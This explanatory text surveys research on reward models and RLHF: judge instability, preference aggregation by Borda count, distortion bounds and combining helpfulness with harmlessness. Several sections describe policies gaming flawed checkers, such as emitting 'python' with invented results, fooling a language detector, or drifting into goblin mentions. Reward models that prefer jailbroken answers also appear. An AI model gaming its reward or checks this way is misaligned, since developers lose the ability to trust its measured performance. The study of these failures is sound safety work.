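A reward model's average accuracy can stay stable while many of its individual rankings change. In *RMGAP*, Zhou and Li (2026) gave reward models four responses in different styles and three paraphrases of a request that called for one of those styles. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, which had the highest accuracy on pairs, ranked the four responses identically under all three paraphrases only 58% of the time. For general-purpose language models that had to write out a complete ranking, the figure was 16% for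 Qwen3-235B and 10% for DeepSeek-V3.2. This measure is strict, because four responses have 24 possible orders and swapping two nearly equal responses counts as a failure. Still, the much larger models were less stable than the 8-billion-parameter reward model, so size alone doesn't make rankings stable.

Rescoring the same response many times can average out a judge's random variation, but not its reaction to wording. *The Coin Flip Judge?* had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini compare the same two answers 50 times on each of 29 tasks. On average, 13.6% of verdicts differed from the judge's most common verdict. A majority vote over 11 trials was enough to match the 50-trial result 95% of the time. But switching to an equivalent set of instructions changed the majority verdict in a quarter of the cases tested, and GPT-4o-mini favoured the answer shown first on 21 of 29 tasks. More votes under the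 same instructions would make such a preference look more certain without removing it.

Random variation matters even less when a developer needs only an overall average. *MÖVE* (2026), a set of tests for language models in the German public sector, had GPT-4o mini score 200 examples per task ten times. The resulting uncertainty range for the average score was only 0.009 to 0.021 wide, depending on the measure. But a policy in training responds to individual scores, and it can exploit any consistent preference in them.

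### An arithmetic task with planted errors

The tests described so far measured reward models. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) instead measured what a policy learns from a checker whose errors depend on features of the answer. They used sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, for which a perfect checker is available, so they could plant an error in the training checker and still track how many answers were truly correct.

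They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B for 500 steps with a variant of GRPO. Each step used 64 new problems and four answers to each. Some planted errors were random. Others always followed a rule, such as accepting every answer that contained a particular word. After training, the models solved these shares of new problems at the first attempt:

| Error in the checker | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B | Outcome |
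|---|---|---|---|
| (before training) | 20.6% | 16.2% | |
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% | normal learning |
| Accepts a random half of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% | delay |
| Rejects a random half of correct answers | 84.1% | 80.0% | delay |
| Rejects correct answers that use a common equation format | 85.2% | 93.0% | delay |
| Accepts wrong answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% | plateau |
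| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% | plateau |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% | collapse |

Egashira and colleagues call a result a delay if accuracy stays behind normal training but ends at a similar level, a plateau if it improves and then settles well below the normal level, and a collapse if it falls. They count OLMo with random rejections as a delay, although its accuracy was still 13.5 points behind normal training when training stopped.

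The plateaus occurred because the policy learned to earn the reward without getting the sum right. When the checker accepted approximate answers, the false-positive rate rose to nearly 100% within about 50 steps. Almost every answer then received the same reward, so the policy had little to learn from.

The pattern held across three random seeds and in a larger model, OLMo3-32B, but it depended on the starting model. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct never wrote "python" during training, so rewarding that word had no effect.

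### Why "Certainly" and "python" had different effects

Both keywords earned a full reward whether or not the answer was correct, but they had different effects on the rest of the response. The policy that learned to write "Certainly" began with it and then usually worked through the sum properly. The one that learned "python" wrote something that looked like a program, followed by an invented result. For the sum above, it answered about −33.05 instead of 79.637.

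Egashira and colleagues measure this difference with a phrase's conditional advantage. They average the advantages that all answers containing the phrase would have had with a perfect checker. A positive value means answers with the phrase are more often correct than the policy's other answers to the same problems.

They then trained OLMo3-7B 51 more times, each time rewarding a different three-word phrase. Four of the runs show the pattern:

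| Rewarded phrase | Share of answers at the start | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |

The phrases with positive conditional advantages spread along with correct answers, and accuracy plateaued. "Reason step by" is part of the prompt, and the policy learned to repeat the prompt over and over instead of answering. "Let me verify" was also associated with wrong answers, but it was rarer at the start and disappeared during training, leaving accuracy almost normal.

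A correct answer and an answer with the rewarded phrase earn the same reward, so the two behaviors compete. As with the mediocre response in Shang and colleagues' analysis, the initially more common one tends to grow faster. That may be why a rare phrase attached to wrong answers did not become dominant, while one about twice as common did.

### Why false negatives did less harm

Training makes the checker's false negatives rarer and its false positives more common. The policy earns more reward by avoiding formats in which the checker rejects correct answers, and by using words that lead the checker to accept wrong ones.

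A checker with only false negatives also never rewards a wrong answer, so the policy has to get the sum right to earn the reward, whatever form it gives the answer in. If the checker has false positives, the policy can earn the full reward with a wrong sum.

In their most extreme test of false negatives, Egashira and colleagues gave zero reward to every answer in English. Almost all correct answers received no reward at first, but accuracy eventually rose. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to fool the language detector by adding repetitive English words. Measuring accuracy alone would have missed that both policies had moved away from giving correct answers in ordinary English.

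False negatives do more harm when the checker rejects every answer to a question, because the policy then learns nothing from that question, as with inactive answer keys. This may be a common problem with checkers written by AI systems. *Veritas* (2026) tested such checkers on 33 tasks from Terminal-Bench, in which AI agents work through a computer's command line. Depending on the system that wrote them, the checkers accepted a known correct solution on only 30% to 52% of tasks and rejected an attempt that did nothing on 64% to 100%. The benchmark's official checkers more often made the opposite error of accepting wrong solutions, which is more dangerous if a policy can learn to produce such solutions.

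### What an average error rate leaves out

In Rad and colleagues' theory of random errors, Youden's index (J) determines whether accuracy rises or falls. Egashira and colleagues argue that it isn't enough for systematic errors, and the "python" result shows why. That checker accepted every correct answer, so its true-positive rate was always 1 and

J = 1 − (false-positive rate)

which can fall to zero but never below. The theory would therefore allow learning to stop, but not accuracy to fall. Yet OLMo's accuracy fell from 16.2% to 2.0%.

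The theory treats all wrong answers as equally likely to be accepted. Here, wrong answers with "python" earned as much as correct ones, and the rest earned nothing. Averaging over all wrong answers hides this difference, and the average changes during training. When few answers contain the keyword, the checker's false-positive rate is low and J is close to 1, but J approaches zero as the policy adopts the keyword. Measuring the checker's accuracy before training would not reveal this problem.

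Egashira and colleagues also tested versions of the checker that accepted approximate answers only when they were too high, or only when they were too low. This halved the range of wrong answers it accepted, but training went worse, especially for OLMo. They suggest that the one-sided reward taught the policy to overestimate or underestimate. A checker that makes fewer errors can therefore do more harm if it only accepts wrong answers that are off in the same direction.

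Moderate random errors in the reward only slow learning, and the same is apparently true of many systematic false negatives. It can also be true of systematic false positives that are hard to exploit. When the checker accepted any answer of a certain length, the policy usually didn't learn to produce that length reliably. The false-positive rate mostly stayed below 30%, and training was delayed.

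The damage was also smaller when the checker was inconsistent about the keyword itself. Egashira and colleagues repeated the "python" experiment with a checker that only sometimes accepted wrong answers containing the word. When it accepted them 80% of the time, learning was much slower but no longer collapsed completely. Qwen's accuracy fell at first and began to recover after about 100 steps. When it accepted them 50% of the time, the policy didn't exploit the word, and training was almost normal.

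A possible explanation is that an answer's advantage depends on how its reward compares with the policy's average. If the checker accepts wrong answers containing the keyword half the time, they earn 0.5 on average, while correct answers earn 1. Once the policy's average reward rises above 0.5, these wrong answers have a negative advantage on average, and training moves the policy away from them. If the checker always accepts the keyword, they earn the maximum reward of 1, so their advantage never turns negative.

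Occasionally using a perfect checker also helped. Using it for one step in ten was mostly enough to prevent the plateaus, but the "python" runs needed it every second step. The policy usually kept using the keyword but learned to combine it with correct reasoning. Such a checker may not exist for harder tasks. All these results also come from one kind of arithmetic problem, with errors that the researchers designed to be simple.

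### Weak tests in real training data

Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, studied errors that nobody had planted. MBPP, a widely used collection of short Python problems, checks each program with about three tests, and some wrong programs pass them. An extended version, MBPP+, adds about 105 tests per problem. Zhang trained the same model on the same 250 problems with each set of tests, using five random seeds and 400 steps of GRPO with β = 0. Zhang preregistered the study, fixing the main questions and analysis methods before collecting the data.

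Training on the weak original tests did little measurable harm. On 292 new problems, Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct scored 0.20 percentage points lower after training on the original tests than after training on the additional ones. The 90% confidence interval for this loss ran from −0.42 to 0.74 points, below the 1.5-point limit that Zhang had set in advance for a small loss.

The policy received many undeserved rewards. About 15% of the programs that passed the original tests failed the additional ones. Zhang checked all 2,821 of these failures and found that about 48% of the programs were wrong. Most of the others failed because of problems with the additional tests, such as rejecting correct code or using invalid inputs.

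The share of undeserved rewards went from 14.5% to 15.2% during training, a change within the margin of error. It should have grown if the policy had learned to exploit the weak tests. The untrained models already made the same characteristic mistakes, and the weak tests failed to catch them. Zhang could therefore predict fairly accurately which problems would produce undeserved rewards by testing 16 programs per problem before training.

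Two other small models, from DeepSeek and Meta, showed no growth either, even when Zhang trained them for 800 steps. The evidence is weaker for Meta's Llama-3.2-1B, because the experiment had a roughly 63% chance of missing a four-point rise.

### Why the two studies differ

Both studies involve systematic false positives, but the features that earned the reward differed in how widely they worked. The word "python" works on every sum, whereas a faulty program that passes the tests for one problem usually earns nothing on the next, so the policy has to find each weakness separately. Even on the problem that produced the most persistent genuine errors, all 55 wrong programs were different, so the policy had not converged on a single trick.

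Passing three tests also requires a program that mostly works, so the reward still favours something close to the right behaviour, much as it did with "Certainly". When a correct program and a faulty one both pass in the same group, GRPO gives them the same advantage, so the reward doesn't favour the faulty one. But in about 12% of the groups where the Qwen model had at least one passing program, every passing program was faulty, and those updates rewarded only faulty code.

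Errors confined to particular questions can still do harm. In Zhu and Kang's study, each wrong answer key also affected only one question, but it could make J negative for that question, and the wrong keys caused substantial damage. Weak tests, by contrast, normally still accept correct programs, so J stays positive.

The loss in Zhang's study was also small partly because training with either set of tests improved accuracy by only about two points overall, compared with 65 points or more for normal training in the arithmetic study. A loss of 0.75 points, the largest plausible loss according to Zhang's main analysis, would be about a third of the improvement in Zhang's study. Zhang limits the conclusions to models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, short problems and the training lengths tested. A more capable policy working on longer tasks might find weaknesses that it can use repeatedly.

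Some real reward models favour reusable features. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains why the company's chatbots had begun to mention goblins and gremlins. A reward meant to encourage ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality tended to favour answers with creature words. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI examined, answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins scored higher than other answers to the same problem. Such words are reusable because a creature can fit into an answer on almost any subject.

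The habit also spread to answers without the Nerdy instructions, although only answers with them could earn the reward. Mentions of goblins and gremlins rose during training by nearly the same proportion in both. OpenAI suspects a feedback loop, because some of the model's own answers were used as examples in later training. It retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data. GPT-5.5 had already begun training by then, and it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than its predecessor.

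## Disagreement between people and how it is aggregated

A policy can learn to mention goblins because the word is part of the response, but it usually can't learn who gave a rating because developers pool the raters' comparisons before training. When raters disagree, the training method has to combine their preferences into one ranking. The position of a response they disagree about can depend on which other responses they compared it with.

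### What a disagreement rate measures

Raters disagree on about 37% of comparisons in Anthropic's dataset, but very different splits on individual comparisons can produce the same overall rate. If every comparison split raters about 75 to 25, two randomly chosen raters would disagree about 37% of the time. They would disagree just as often if 74% of comparisons split raters evenly and the other 26% were unanimous. Every comparison would have a clear majority preference to train on in the first case, but only the unanimous 26% would in the second.

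The rate doesn't show why people disagree either. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse found that people who answered the same political questions months apart often gave almost unrelated answers, apparently because they had no settled opinion. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that ratings of chatbots can have the same problem, especially when the question is abstract or involves values. When they removed the most inconsistent raters from a dataset of harm ratings, the majority verdict flipped for 18.6% of prompts. On those prompts, a developer who trained on majority verdicts would push the policy in opposite directions depending on whether the inconsistent raters were included.

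Some of those verdicts would probably have flipped even if raters had been removed at random, because that also changes close votes. But removing the inconsistent raters shifted the average harm rating by 13.2 points out of 100, which random removal is unlikely to do. The flips don't show which verdicts were right. Consistent raters may share a background or an outlook. If so, a developer who keeps only their ratings loses other people's values along with the noise.

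Ghafouri and colleagues recommend handling disagreement according to its cause. Developers should exclude or give less weight to ratings from people with no real opinion, and should improve the questions when people form opinions on the spot. If raters interpret a word such as "helpful" differently, developers should fix the instructions. They should use methods that preserve a range of views only for disagreement that remains after these checks. Some wavering is still informative, since a rater who picks A over B in 75% of contexts has a weak preference for A.

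Weighting raters by reliability can reverse the direction of training. Suppose six raters prefer A and four prefer B, but A's supporters waver, so each gets half the weight of a B supporter. The weighted vote is then 3 to 4, and training moves the policy toward B. This is an improvement if the six were guessing, but if they wavered because they saw merit in both responses, the weighting lets the people with the firmest opinions decide.

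If a developer treats real disagreement as error, they average out the minority's preference as a mistake, and a small β then almost eliminates it from the policy. If they treat error as real disagreement, the policy preserves mistakes as if they were a point of view, or a personalised model learns the "taste" of someone who answered at random.

### Why pooled comparisons follow Borda count

With only two responses, training favors the one most raters prefer. With three or more, Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that a reward model trained on pooled comparisons ranks them by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each response by the share of raters who prefer it to each alternative, averaged over the alternatives.

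Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) prove in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that, among responses compared against the same rivals, the one with the higher average win rate gets the higher score. Training adjusts each response's score until its predicted win rate, averaged over the rivals in the data, equals its actual average win rate. If the two differed, a small change in the score would improve the fit. A higher score means a higher predicted win rate against the same rivals, so the response with the higher actual win rate must have the higher score. The proof assumes unlimited data and a reward model that can give every response any score.

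Borda count favours responses that are widely acceptable over responses that some people love and others hate. Suppose that 55 of 100 raters rank A first, C second and B last, while the other 45 rank C first, B second and A last. If raters compare every pair equally often, the results are:

| Response | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | | 55% | 55% | 1.10 |
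| B | 45% | | 0% | 0.45 |
| C | 45% | 100% | | 1.45 |

If 55% of raters rank three responses in the order A, C, B, from best to worst, and the other 45% rank them C, B, A, then A is the Condorcet winner, meaning that a majority prefers it to each of the others. But C has the highest Borda score, because everyone prefers it to B, while only 55% prefer A to B. A Bradley–Terry reward model fitted to these preferences, with each pair compared equally often, scores C 0.53 higher than A. It therefore predicts that 63% of raters prefer C to A, when only 45% do.

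A small β turns this error into a large change in the policy. If the three responses start out equally likely, training at β = 0.1 reduces A's probability from 33% to about 0.5% and gives C nearly all the rest. Without B in the comparisons, A beats C by 55 to 45, and the same training raises A's probability from 50% to 88%. People's opinions of A and C are the same in both cases, so whether training raises or lowers A's probability depends on whether the comparisons include B, which nobody ranks first.

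B can have this effect even when it is uncommon. If A and C appear in the comparisons equally often, C overtakes A as soon as B makes up more than a tenth of the sampled responses. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) gives a more extreme example with two equally large groups of raters. Increasing one response's share of the comparisons from 2% to 4% reverses how DPO ranks the other two. This result holds even with unlimited comparisons, so more data doesn't solve the problem.

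Language models make such imbalances likely because they often write the same answer in many slightly different ways. Each paraphrase of B adds another response that C beats easily. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy that gives a response less weight when many others are similar to it. This keeps the scores stable when near-copies are added, but it requires choosing a measure of similarity.

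Borda count is also vulnerable to strategic voting. If A's 55 supporters falsely rank C last, C's Borda score falls to 0.90, B's rises to 1.00, and A wins with 1.10. Ordinary raters probably have little reason to do this and may not know which responses are competing with their favourite, but an organised group could influence a model this way.

### Mixing helpfulness and harmlessness labels

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested how pooling affects reward models. They used Anthropic's dataset, in which half the labels judge helpfulness and half judge harmlessness. They trained one reward model on each half and a third on both halves. The third model's training data did not indicate which criterion applied to which label.

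They then used jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. For each prompt, the reward model scored one safe response and one harmful response. The jailbreak rate is how often the harmful one scored higher. They also measured how often each reward model agreed with human judgements of helpfulness on ordinary prompts:

| Training labels | Jailbreak rate | Helpfulness accuracy |
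|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The reward model trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness labels prefers the harmful response for a quarter of the jailbreaks. Siththaranjan and colleagues explain this by Borda count, under which a detailed answer to a dangerous question can win overall because it is so much more helpful than a refusal, even though it loses on harmlessness. Developers who had recorded which criterion each label was based on could have trained two reward models and chosen how to combine them.

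When nobody recorded the criterion behind each label, distributional preference learning can help detect the conflict. It gives each response a range of possible scores instead of one, and the range is wide where the labels conflict. In one version of the method, the response explained 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness labels and 77% for the harmlessness labels, but only 53% for the combined labels. The drop suggests that something other than the response affected the labels.

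Estimating the range didn't by itself reduce the jailbreak rate, which was 32.1% in a second version when the researchers used the average score. The rate fell to 13.4% when they judged each response by the low end of its range, and helpfulness accuracy stayed at 66.2%. This rule deliberately moves a policy away from contested responses, which is sensible when the conflict is between helpfulness and serious harm. It could be a bad rule for the college-admissions chatbot, because it would penalize information about a grant that some students need and others merely find irrelevant. The experiment measured only reward models, so it doesn't show how a chatbot trained on them would behave.

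### What anonymous votes can't reveal

The admissions example also shows how a majority can outvote a minority with more at stake. Suppose 80% of students are well off and lose 1 point of value by reading about the grant, while the other 20% gain 10 points. Mentioning the grant is worth +1.2 points on average. But 80% of raters prefer the response without it, so the reward model scores that response 1.39 higher, and training moves the policy away from mentioning the grant, even though doing so has more value on average.

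Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the Borda ranking matches the ranking by average value if hidden context adds the same kind of independent random variation to every response. The grant does not meet this condition because its value varies much more between students than the value of other content does.

Shirali and colleagues show that no method can reliably recover the ranking of responses by average value from anonymous comparisons. Suppose every like and dislike in a group of raters becomes 100 times stronger, and completely indifferent people then join until the original raters make up only 1% of the total. The average value of every response stays the same, but at least 99% of the labels are now coin flips. Larger numbers bring the votes as close to random as one likes, whichever response is best.

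In their example about summaries, one third of users strongly prefer long ones, one third strongly prefer short ones, and the rest slightly prefer medium ones. Long and short summaries have the highest average value, but raters would choose a medium summary over a long or short one about 50.3% of the time, so DPO ranks medium summaries first.

The same problem arises when a response splits raters evenly. Halpern and colleagues point out that one comparison per person can't distinguish an indifferent population from one split into two camps with strong opposing preferences. Asking each person for a second comparison helps, because the two answers are correlated when a person has strong preferences and uncorrelated when they are indifferent. Under some assumptions about how preferences are structured, two comparisons per person are enough to identify the types of rater and how common each is.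 The time a rater takes to choose can also indicate how strong their preference is.

Shirali and colleagues use such paired labels to estimate how much raters differ, then adjust DPO's loss to approximately correct for it. If every type of user labels every pair, they can construct a loss that finds the best policy exactly, but it uses only the pairs on which all types agree. They prove that no loss that trains the policy directly, without a reward model, can use the other pairs and still be exact. Developers who want to learn from the disagreements have to train separate reward models for different types of user, which takes more resources.

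### How much value is lost

Since no method can always find the best policy, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, ask how bad the result can be. They define distortion as the worst-case ratio of the best possible policy's average utility to that of the policy a method learns. Utility is how much a person values a response, on a scale from 0 to 1. A distortion of 2 means that users might get, on average, only half the utility that the best policy would give them.

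They assume that each rater follows a personal Bradley–Terry model, choosing A over B with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−s × (u(A) − u(B))))

where u is the rater's utility and s measures how reliably the rater picks the response they value more. (The paper writes β for s, but it has nothing to do with the penalty for leaving the reference policy.) If each person makes one comparison, the lowest distortion that any method can guarantee is

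(s / 2) × (1 + e^(−s)) / (1 − e^(−s))

This gives the following guarantees:

| s | Chance of choosing a response worth 1 over one worth 0 | Guaranteed share of the best average utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 92% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 39% |
| 10 | over 99.99% | 20% |

More reliable raters make the guarantee worse because their choices give less information about how much better one response is than another. A rater who always picks the better response does so whether it is slightly or vastly better. A less reliable rater makes more mistakes when the difference is small, so the size of the difference can be inferred from how often they make mistakes.

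Nash learning from human feedback achieves this best possible guarantee. It does not use a reward model and instead treats training as a game between two policies. Each policy produces a response, and a random rater picks the one they prefer. The goal is a policy that no other policy can beat more than half the time. In the running example, with no limit on distance from the reference policy, the learned policy always gives response A, whether or not B is in the data.

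Sometimes no response beats all the others. If a third of raters rank three responses A–B–C, a third B–C–A and a third C–A–B, then two-thirds prefer A to B, two-thirds B to C, and two-thirds C to A. Nash learning gives each response a probability of one third. A reward model gives all three the same score, so reinforcement learning leaves their starting probabilities unchanged.

Gölz and colleagues find that the guarantees for RLHF and DPO are weaker. Without a limit on how far the policy can move, their distortion grows at least linearly and at most quadratically with s. With a limit, it can grow exponentially. It has no upper bound if the two responses in each comparison aren't sampled independently.

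In *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, Oko, Ulichney and colleagues trace the exponential loss to a mismatch between the responses that raters compare and the responses that the reference policy tends to give. They study a version of RLHF that caps the rewards. If raters compare responses drawn from the reference policy, the distortion of this version grows only in proportion to s, as it does for the best possible method. Otherwise, in a typical case, it grows roughly in proportion to s × B, where B is the natural logarithm of the largest possible ratio between a response's frequencies in the two sets. If no response is more than 100 times as common in one set as in the other, B is about 4.6.

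The two papers are compatible. Gölz and colleagues show that RLHF can fail badly, and Oko and colleagues show that a mismatch between the responses raters compare and those the starting model would write makes this possible. The mismatch is small in the standard procedure, because the starting model writes the responses being compared. It is likely to be larger when developers reuse old comparisons or buy data containing other models' responses.

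The plain-language summary of *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* describes the matched case as "nearly as useful on average as the best possible model". The theorem is less optimistic, since it allows a large loss when s is large. But all these figures are for the worst case, and typical losses may be much smaller.

A better guarantee also doesn't mean a better result in every case. In the running example, suppose A's supporters value A at 1 and C at 0.9, while the other raters value C at 1 and A at 0. C then has an average utility of 0.945 and A has 0.55, so Borda count makes the better choice. If A's supporters instead value C at 0.1 and the other raters value A at 0.9, A is better, by 0.955 to 0.505. Raters who always pick the response they prefer would cast the same votes in both cases.

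### One label per pair

Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, ask why RLHF works well in practice if it can rank a Condorcet winner below another response. They answer that developers usually collect only one label per pair, so the recorded vote on each pair is unanimous. They prove that if one response wins all its recorded comparisons, the reward model scores it highest.

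However, the theorem concerns the winner in the recorded labels, which may differ from the winner among all raters. Suppose a different randomly chosen rater labels each pair in the running example. A wins both of its comparisons about 30% of the time (0.55 × 0.55). C wins both of its comparisons 45% of the time, because it always beats B. In the remaining 25%, the labels form a cycle and all three responses get equal scores. C is therefore still the most likely winner. If one randomly chosen rater instead labels all three pairs, A wins 55% of the time and C 45%.

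When a real reward model is trained on many similar prompts with one label each, conflicting labels act much like several labels on one prompt, so the ranking may return to Borda count.

Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that the benefit of single labels is largely accidental. They recommend that developers who collect several labels per pair replace those labels with one for the majority's choice before training. The reward model then ranks responses by how many rivals they beat, known as the Copeland rule. A beats two rivals, C beats one and B none, so training favours A again. However, a 51% majority counts as much as a unanimous one, and the method needs many more labels.

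They argue that choosing a single winner may be the wrong goal for a model that can vary its responses. In their view, an ideal policy would give each response in proportion to the number of people who rank it first, so 55% A and 45% C in the example. Standard RLHF doesn't guarantee these proportions when preferences conflict in ways that the Bradley–Terry model can't represent. Picking one person at random and following their preference does produce them. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, prove that this "random dictatorship" gives nobody a reason to lie about their preferences, assuming that each person's utility is a weighted sum of known features.

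### Protecting a minority or serving each group separately

A maximin policy makes the worst-off group as well off as possible. To compare it with the other approaches, suppose that each group in the running example values its first choice at 1, its second at 0.5 and its last at 0:

| Policy | Utility for the 55 | Utility for the 45 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always A (Nash learning) | 1 | 0 | 0.55 |
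| Always C (Borda count) | 0.5 | 1 | 0.73 |
| 55% A, 45% C (random dictatorship) | 0.78 | 0.45 | 0.63 |
| 33% A, 67% C (maximin) | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| A for the 55, C for the 45 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Maximin gives the smaller group much more than majority rule does. It also ignores group sizes. If only one person in 100 preferred C to A, the maximin policy would still give C two-thirds of the time.

Shirali and colleagues object that comparisons can't determine which group is worst off, because they reveal only differences between a group's utilities. Adding 10 to the utility a group assigns to every response leaves all its choices the same but can change which group is worst off. On this view, only an average or another weighted sum gives the same ranking of responses whatever constants are added to the groups' utilities.

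Developers can still use maximin despite the objection if they are willing to choose a baseline. The table sets each group's last choice to 0 and its first to 1. Wojtowicz and colleagues instead measure each person's gain or loss against a random choice between the two options. Choosing either baseline requires a judgement about fairness that can't be derived from the votes.

Wojtowicz and colleagues also propose a compromise that maximises average utility while limiting how much any person or group can lose. Maximin is a special case of this approach. If each group in the example had to receive a utility of at least 0.6, the best policy would give A 20% of the time and C 80%. The average utility would be 0.69, between the results for maximin and Borda count.

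No single policy can match the last row of the table, which gives each group its own favourite. In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) propose GLHF, an extension of Nash learning that looks for a policy that no fixed alternative can clearly beat within any group. It learns from one comparison per user, provided that the system knows which groups each user belongs to. Groups can overlap, so one person might count as both a student and a parent.

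They tested GLHF with people's ratings of four coffees, from which they simulated one comparison per person. For each method, they looked at the group whose utility fell furthest below what the best single policy for that group would have provided. On average, that policy would have given the group 8% more utility than GLHF did and 28% more than ordinary Nash learning did. Choosing between four coffees is much simpler than answering open-ended questions, so GLHF's advantage could be quite different for a chatbot.

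Knowing someone's group helps only if it predicts what they want. Brodkey and colleagues prove that when it doesn't, separate policies for each group have no better worst-case guarantee than a single policy. Shirali and colleagues add that one policy for everyone may be preferable where a shared standard of truth or safety matters more than individual taste. Where separate policies are appropriate, the same contested response can become more likely for one group and less likely for another.

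## Conflicts between criteria and between contexts

A response can deserve opposite scores on different criteria, as when lock-picking instructions score well for helpfulness and badly for harmlessness. Collecting more ratings would only confirm both scores. Whether training moves the policy toward such a response depends on how developers combine the scores and whether the policy can detect which criterion applies.

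### Four ways to combine two scores

Suppose response A explains how to pick a lock and scores +1 for helpfulness and −1 for harmlessness. Response B is bland and scores 0 on both. Response C explains in general terms how locks work, recommends a locksmith, and scores +0.3 on both. Developers could turn each pair of scores into one reward in several ways:

| Rule | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal sum | 0 | 0 | 0.6 |
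| 60% helpfulness, 40% harmlessness | 0.2 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Lower of the two scores | −1 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Helpfulness, provided harmlessness is at least 0 | not allowed | 0 | 0.3 |

If the policy can give only A or B, the equal sum favours neither, the 60/40 weighting moves the policy toward A, and the other two rules move it toward B. Once C is available, it has the highest reward under every rule, so training moves the policy away from A and B toward C, which neither criterion penalises. A would have a higher reward than C only if helpfulness had more than 65% of the weight. B can't have the highest reward under any weighting, because C scores higher on both criteria.

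Under the 60/40 weighting, if the three responses start out equally likely, training first raises A's probability and then lowers it. This happens because A's reward of 0.2 is initially above the average of 0.17, but the average rises past 0.2 as C becomes more common. At β = 0.1, A ends at 26%, down from 33%. Without C, the same training would have raised A from 50% to 88%.

All this assumes that the policy sometimes produces C. In 2022, Anthropic trained its early assistants on a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, and they often gave evasive answers to sensitive questions. Its researchers later attributed this to the raters, who had rewarded evasiveness in response to harmful requests. An evasive answer is easy to write and rarely harmful, while an answer like C takes more skill. If C is rare at the start, a common but mediocre response can displace it during training,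 as Shang and colleagues showed for a single reward.

### Limiting harm instead of trading it off

In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) had raters rank each pair of responses separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. The raters also labelled each response as safe or unsafe after checking it against 14 categories of harm. For the prompt "How to become a serial killer", a well-organised answer ranks higher for helpfulness, but a refusal ranks higher for harmlessness. One model learns to predict the helpfulness rankings, and a second, the cost model, learns to predict harm. The safety labels also give the cost scale a meaningful zero, which ordinary reward scores lack, so that a response with a positive cost counts as unsafe.

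Leaving out the β penalty, training then maximises

average helpfulness − λ × average cost

and adjusts λ along the way. If the average cost is above the limit, λ rises, and if it is below, λ falls. λ works like the weights in the table, except that the policy's own record sets it, so developers don't have to guess the right value in advance. The two approaches can also be combined. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) gives each ordinary criterion a fixed weight and each hard limit its own adjustable λ.

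After three rounds of this training, human evaluators found Alpaca-7B, a small early chatbot, both more helpful and less harmful. Dai and colleagues also report that the adjustable λ balanced the two goals better than a fixed weighting. Alpaca-7B initially gave many harmful answers, so it had plenty of room to improve on both criteria at once.

Safe RLHF limits the average cost, not the cost of each response, which changes the result in the example. If cost is the negative of the harmlessness score, A costs 1, B costs 0 and C costs −0.3. Always giving C would earn an average helpfulness of 0.3, but giving A 23% of the time and C 77% of the time earns 0.46 at an average cost of zero. Training therefore leads the policy to keep giving A, as often as C's negative cost can offset.

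In *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) call this "safety compensation". In their example, a response with a cost of −10 to one prompt makes up for a response with a cost of 5 to another. To prevent this, they replace negative costs with zero, so C cannot offset A and the policy prefers C as soon as λ exceeds 0.7. They tested this rule on a model that already met the average limit although nearly half of its responses were unsafe. Further training with the average limit made it no safer, while training with the new rule reduced the number of unsafe responses.

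Neither rule guarantees that the finished policy respects the limit. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) raises this objection to Safe RLHF and proposes a constraint that the trained model must satisfy with high probability. Any such guarantee applies to the cost model's scores, so its reliability depends on the cost model's accuracy.

### Penalising disagreement between reward models

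Some developers train several reward models, known as an ensemble, and lower the reward of responses on which they disagree:

reward = mean score − k × (variance of the scores)

If one reward model scored helpfulness and another harmlessness, A's scores would have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. With k = 0.5, A's reward would be −0.5, while B and C would keep their rewards of 0 and 0.3. Training would move the policy away from A even if B were the only alternative.

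Most ensembles, however, consist of reward models trained on the same comparisons from different random starting points. Disagreement between them shows where there is too little data to determine a score. In 2023, Coste and colleagues found that penalising this disagreement reduced over-optimisation, in which the policy's score keeps rising while its real quality falls. Eisenstein and colleagues found in the same year that ensembles reduced over-optimisation but did not eliminate it, because the members often made the same errors.

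An ensemble of this kind can miss a conflict between criteria altogether. If every member learns from the same pool of mixed labels, each will give A roughly the same middling score. The members agree, so the penalty is close to zero. (Distributional preference learning can still detect it from the spread of the labels.)

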